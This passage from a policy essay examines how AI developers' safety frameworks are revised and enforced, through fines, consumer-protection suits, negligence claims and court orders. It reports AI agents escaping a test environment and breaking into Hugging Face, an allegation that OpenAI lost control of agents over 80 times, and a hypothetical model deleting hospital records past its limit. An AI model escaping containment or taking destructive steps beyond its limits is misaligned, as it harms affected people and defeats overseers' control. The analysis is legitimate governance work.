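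The fifth step can lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose company A's filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, company B's stop 95%, and company C releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 80%. Clauses like these could let A and B drop to 80% as well. If company D then enters at 60%, the others could follow again without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. A fixed minimum, such as a promise never to go below 95%, would stop the decline at that level.

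The company that wants to relax its safeguards usually also decides whether a rival has gone ahead. It has an incentive to conclude that the rival has, and it may know little about the rival's unreleased safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

In Anthropic's version, by contrast, competitors' behaviour can create a duty to delay. Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches their overall level of risk reduction.

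These duties are serious on paper but may seldom apply. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely, and the second duty does not apply if even one competitor is careless. So when several companies are close together and one is careless, the policy does not require a delay. If Anthropic relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead despite high risk, it must explain the comparison. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the risk report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body created to protect its public mission.

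Defenders also make the good argument that a company under enough pressure will relax its safeguards anyway, and with a clause written in advance the public at least knows when to expect it. This supports a clause that has a definite trigger, requires published evidence about the named rival, sets a fixed minimum for safeguards and gives a date on which the exception ends, but not a general right to relax safeguards to keep up with rivals.

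A law that bound every developer would remove much of the problem. Amodei has asked for one that blocks models past certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a wait of 14 days. The difference roughly shows how much less a company will do alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone.

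### Five checks on revision

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the developer must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. A company could meet either duty with a general description. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of an improvement.

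Drafters have at least four other options. The table applies all five to Anthropic's February revision.

| Check | What it would have revealed | How a company could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | Why Anthropic dropped the pause, which it explained anyway | Explain the main change and skip the rest |
| Full list of changes, with directions | All 86 material changes, including the 27 that its account left out | Decide that an awkward change is not material |
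| Marked-up text | Every edit, but not which edits mattered | Hide a few important edits in a complete rewrite |
| Notice period | The new text before it took effect | Wait until the period ends |
| Approval by an outside body | Whether someone independent accepted the reasons | Promise little at the start, so that it seldom needs to ask |

Zhu recommends the full list of changes. It works best with a redline, because each shows what the other leaves out. In the small revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts did not identify two of them. Anthropic also did not state in any text whether those two made the policy stricter, so readers had to work that out themselves.

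Neither document helps if the old text has disappeared. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the first three were no longer on the hosting site when Zhu collected the files, so nobody could check the changelog against them. Companies also replace files without changing the version number. Meta did this in March 2025 when it deleted the words "match or" from a framework, which then covered only models that exceed the frontier. Requiring companies to keep every dated version online would cost them almost nothing.

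A company that only has to disclose changes can still make any change it likes. Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so critics could object only afterwards. Thirty days' notice would have given employees, customers and officials time to respond. The notice period should apply only to changes that weaken an obligation, since nobody benefits from waiting a month for a stronger safeguard.

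Outside approval is the only one of the five that can stop a change. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board approves revisions after consulting the Trust, but both are part of the company's structure. A regulator would be more independent. However, it would need enough expertise to tell an outdated test from an inconvenient one, and if it acted slowly, a bad test could stay in force. A drafter could limit the regulator's workload by requiring approval only for changes that weaken the obligation.

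An obligation also needs a rule for when changes to it take effect. In the hospital case, the developer could publish its reasons on Thursday, list the new limit of ten and ask for approval. If the model has to meet the limit that was in force when its test began, seven failures still block Friday's release.

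## What happens when an obligation is broken

Suppose the developer in the hospital case releases its model on Friday even though the model took seven destructive steps and the limit was five. The consequences could range from bad publicity to an order to withdraw the model. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Consequence | Who can start it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Anyone | Nothing, though a false accusation may be defamatory |
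| Lost contracts | A customer | Nothing at renewal; a broken term if the contract is still running |
| Action over misleading promises | A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission; in California, also a private party who lost money or property | A statement likely to mislead the public |
| Fine under an AI law | A state attorney general or the European Commission | A breach of the duty, even if nobody was hurt |
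| Damages | The injured patient | An injury, and a careless act or a defect that caused it |
| Order to stop or withdraw | An attorney general or private party, through a court; in the EU, the Commission | Unlawful conduct that is likely to continue, or a serious risk |

### Publicity and lost contracts

A broken obligation can become public without a court case, and developers have changed their behaviour after publicity. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then announced the attack itself. According to a company spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI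 has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps. OpenAI also wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

But publicity depends on someone finding out, and it does the most harm to companies that disclose their failures. A developer that kept a similar break-in quiet would have had less bad publicity.

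A customer who learns of a breach can decline to renew. Leaving earlier usually requires a term in the contract, so a cautious hospital would write the limit of five destructive steps into its agreement with the developer. It could then cancel after a breach without waiting for an official to act. Customers can also press developers to loosen restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company would not lift certain limits on military use of its models. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

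### Promises that mislead the public

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

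Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

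Mission Local reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, which helps explain the state's view. But legal researchers at LawAI call it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable in California, New York or Illinois.

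The state can win the unfair-competition claim by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that OpenAI meant to mislead them. SB 53 is more lenient, since it excuses a developer's false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

Penalties under the older law can also be higher. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, while the older law allows the Attorney General to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, 400 customers would bring the maximum to $1 million, and a million customers would bring it to $2.5 billion. Florida, which sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

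This route requires a statement specific enough to be false. American courts usually treat a line such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that no sensible customer relies on, while a claim of "constant oversight" is easier to disprove.

### Fines in minutes of revenue

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The AGORA text sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

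New York's amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the state legislature first passed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no penalties can have been imposed yet. Illinois's law, which the state's Attorney General will enforce, takes effect on the same day.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026.

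Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 7.8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 3% of a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2025 | $168 million | 22 hours |
| 3% of a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

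A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, unlike a fixed sum. For a developer that has just passed the threshold of $500 million a year, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue, so the American fines are largest, relative to revenue, for the smallest companies they cover. The European method has a flaw too, as the third row shows. Its fines are based on the previous year's turnover, which lags far behind the current revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which took in only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

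Turnover is also a rough measure of what a company gained by breaking a rule. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so the same breach could cost it many times more than it would cost a specialist AI developer. The Commission can correct for this because it has to keep fines proportionate, whereas no official can raise a fine above a $1 million maximum.

### The expected cost of a breach

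Economists often estimate how well a penalty deters by multiplying its size by the chance that the offender has to pay it. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early, and the chance of a fine is 10%. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, and the developer would still be $49 million better off if the fine were certain. With a maximum fine of $2.04 billion, the expected cost is $204 million, and skipping the test is unprofitable if the chance of the full fine exceeds about 2.5%.

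Developers partly control that chance because they hold most of the evidence. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider, and can fine it up to 3% of turnover for an incomplete or misleading answer alone. A developer in Europe therefore has less to gain by withholding evidence.

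The calculation uses the maximum fine, although officials may ask for less, so it can overstate how well the penalty deters. In other ways, it understates the effect of a $1 million fine. It assumes a single violation, although a developer that skipped a test for five models might owe five penalties. It also leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the lawsuits that a finding against the company would encourage. Many people also obey a law because it is the law, and a safety team that wants to run a test has a better argument when the test is compulsory.

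The calculation of what the developer might pay also leaves out the harm the patient might suffer. A penalty large enough to make most developers comply could still be far too small relative to the harm caused by one that doesn't.

### When a company breaks its own framework

A large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own safety framework, because the law requires it to "comply with" the framework it publishes. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, described this as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework can still owe a penalty.

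Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February and OpenAI's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against a misaligned model and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

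OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and said this model lacked that autonomy. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

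The Midas Project could not take the matter to court under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know whether officials rejected the complaint, are still examining it or never considered it. If officials had to publish a short decision on each serious complaint, the public would know the outcome, and other developers would learn how the state interprets an unclear framework.

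A developer has up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new text. If it releases a model during that time without running a test that the published framework requires, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the old rule or followed a new one. California could close this gap by making changes take effect only when they are published.

### Does the law reward vague drafting?

The Codex dispute might lead lawyers to advise AI developers to promise less. OpenAI had a defence only because its framework did not plainly require the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk. SB 53 also leaves the content of the promise to the developer. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as asking companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that writes "we test models appropriately" has given the Attorney General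 very little to enforce.

Officials and courts have ways to penalise vagueness. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each of ten topics, and failing to publish a "compliant document" is a violation. The Attorney General could argue that "we test models appropriately" does not describe an approach. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes, which favours a reading that gives the frameworks some content. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A safety framework is not a contract, but a judge might be persuaded by the same reasoning when a developer relies on ambiguous wording that it wrote.

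Vagueness can also hurt a company in court. A developer accused of carelessness would like to show the jury a precise procedure and records that prove its staff followed it. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", it would have to explain after the accident what it thought was appropriate.

These answers reduce the incentive to make vague promises but don't remove it. Each needs an official willing to spend months litigating what a sentence means, for a penalty of at most $1 million, while a precise promise exposes the company as soon as it falls short. The incentive would be weaker if the law set minimum content, such as a number for each threshold and a date for each test, and penalized an empty framework more heavily than a narrow miss of an ambitious target.

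### Damages and the careful developer

In the hospital case, an injured patient could sue for damages. Under negligence law, the patient has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Under product liability, the patient instead has to show that the product was defective. The main dispute would be over causation, because the developer can blame the hospital for giving the model permission to delete files.

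Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over its chatbot for both negligence and product liability. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports seven cases on behalf of teenagers and adults, which allege that the company released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings. Florida's suit has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and other users. These suits concern harm to individual users, but the courts' decisions about what AI developers owe the people their models affect would also matter in cases about catastrophes.

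Lawyers can use voluntary standards as evidence in such cases, even against a company that never signed them. The jury has to decide what a careful developer would have done, usually by looking at what other developers do. If five leading companies make their models wait for a person's approval before deleting data, the patient's lawyer can call an expert to say so, and the company being sued has to explain why it did not do the same.

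Common practice doesn't settle whether a defendant was negligent. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge whose formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss, ruled against the owners of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. In a negligence case, this ruling would weaken OpenAI's reply to Bonta that every major laboratory has the same problem.

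A company's own rules can be used as evidence against it too. The limit of five destructive steps is evidence that the developer thought seven was too many. American courts commonly let juries hear such evidence without treating the breach of an internal rule as automatic proof of carelessness. Otherwise, a company that set itself a higher standard than the law required would be worse off than one that set none.

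A promise can even create a duty where none existed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness raises the risk or if people relied on the task being done. Suppose the developer tells the hospital that it watches for mass deletions day and night, so the hospital cancels its own alarm system. If nobody at the developer is watching, the patient has a stronger claim than if the developer had said nothing.

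SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under it, but it supports these lawsuits in two ways. The legislature declared that major developers have made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and a plaintiff can quote that against a developer that has no framework. The law also leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a developer can't defeat a negligence claim merely by proving it complied with SB 53.

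### How binding is "morally binding"?

Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", which accurately describes its direct force. No court will fine a signatory that has no auditor on 1 January, and the patient cannot sue for breach of the Accord. Other people can still fairly complain if the companies break their promises, but the text is mostly about what the companies "should" do, so it contains little that they could plainly break.

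Calling the Accord voluntary also understates what the signatories have taken on. If a company announces that an independent auditor checks its controls, and the auditor is actually its own subsidiary, an attorney general can treat the announcement as misleading. A patient's lawyer can present the Accord's four layers as evidence of what six leading developers considered sensible. In both cases the legal force comes from laws that are much older than the Accord and apply even if the companies call it voluntary.

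The Accord leaves its signatories to police themselves, whereas courts and voters can hold a government to its constitution. Trump's comparison of the document to "a constitution", which Basu reports, therefore fails.

### Orders to stop

An order to stop can cost a developer far more than a fine. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day at its third-quarter pace, so a court order halting all its sales for one day could cost it as much as 185 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General halt a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but CSIS finds no such duty in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

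Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 instead seek orders under California's general law. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups filed the other suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants, and the groups want the court to freeze new models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

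The nonprofits have a harder task than Bonta because private parties who sue under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An advocacy group may have to argue that it spent resources responding to the danger. Bonta does not need to show such a loss, but for his nuisance claim he has to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. OpenAI can answer that the July attack hit only one company.

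Authorities have restricted AI models, but not because a company broke a safety framework. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. CSIS notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Governments can act quickly when they have a suitable law. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

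Medical device regulators have a routine power to withdraw products. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates accountability for AI devices under the US Food and Drug Administration as strong, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation, though the ratings are one person's judgement. The agency can withdraw authorisation because device makers need its permission before they sell anything. Frontier AI developers need no such permission, and an American official who wants to stop one usually has to persuade a judge.

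Judges have good reasons to hesitate before ordering a developer to shut down a model. Thousands of businesses may depend on it, and losing it could harm patients in hospitals where it works well. A judge may also lack the expertise to tell whether a model is dangerous or merely embarrassing. A narrower order avoids some of these problems. In the hospital case, a court could forbid the developer to let its model delete records until the model has passed the 500 tasks, and leave the rest of the system running.
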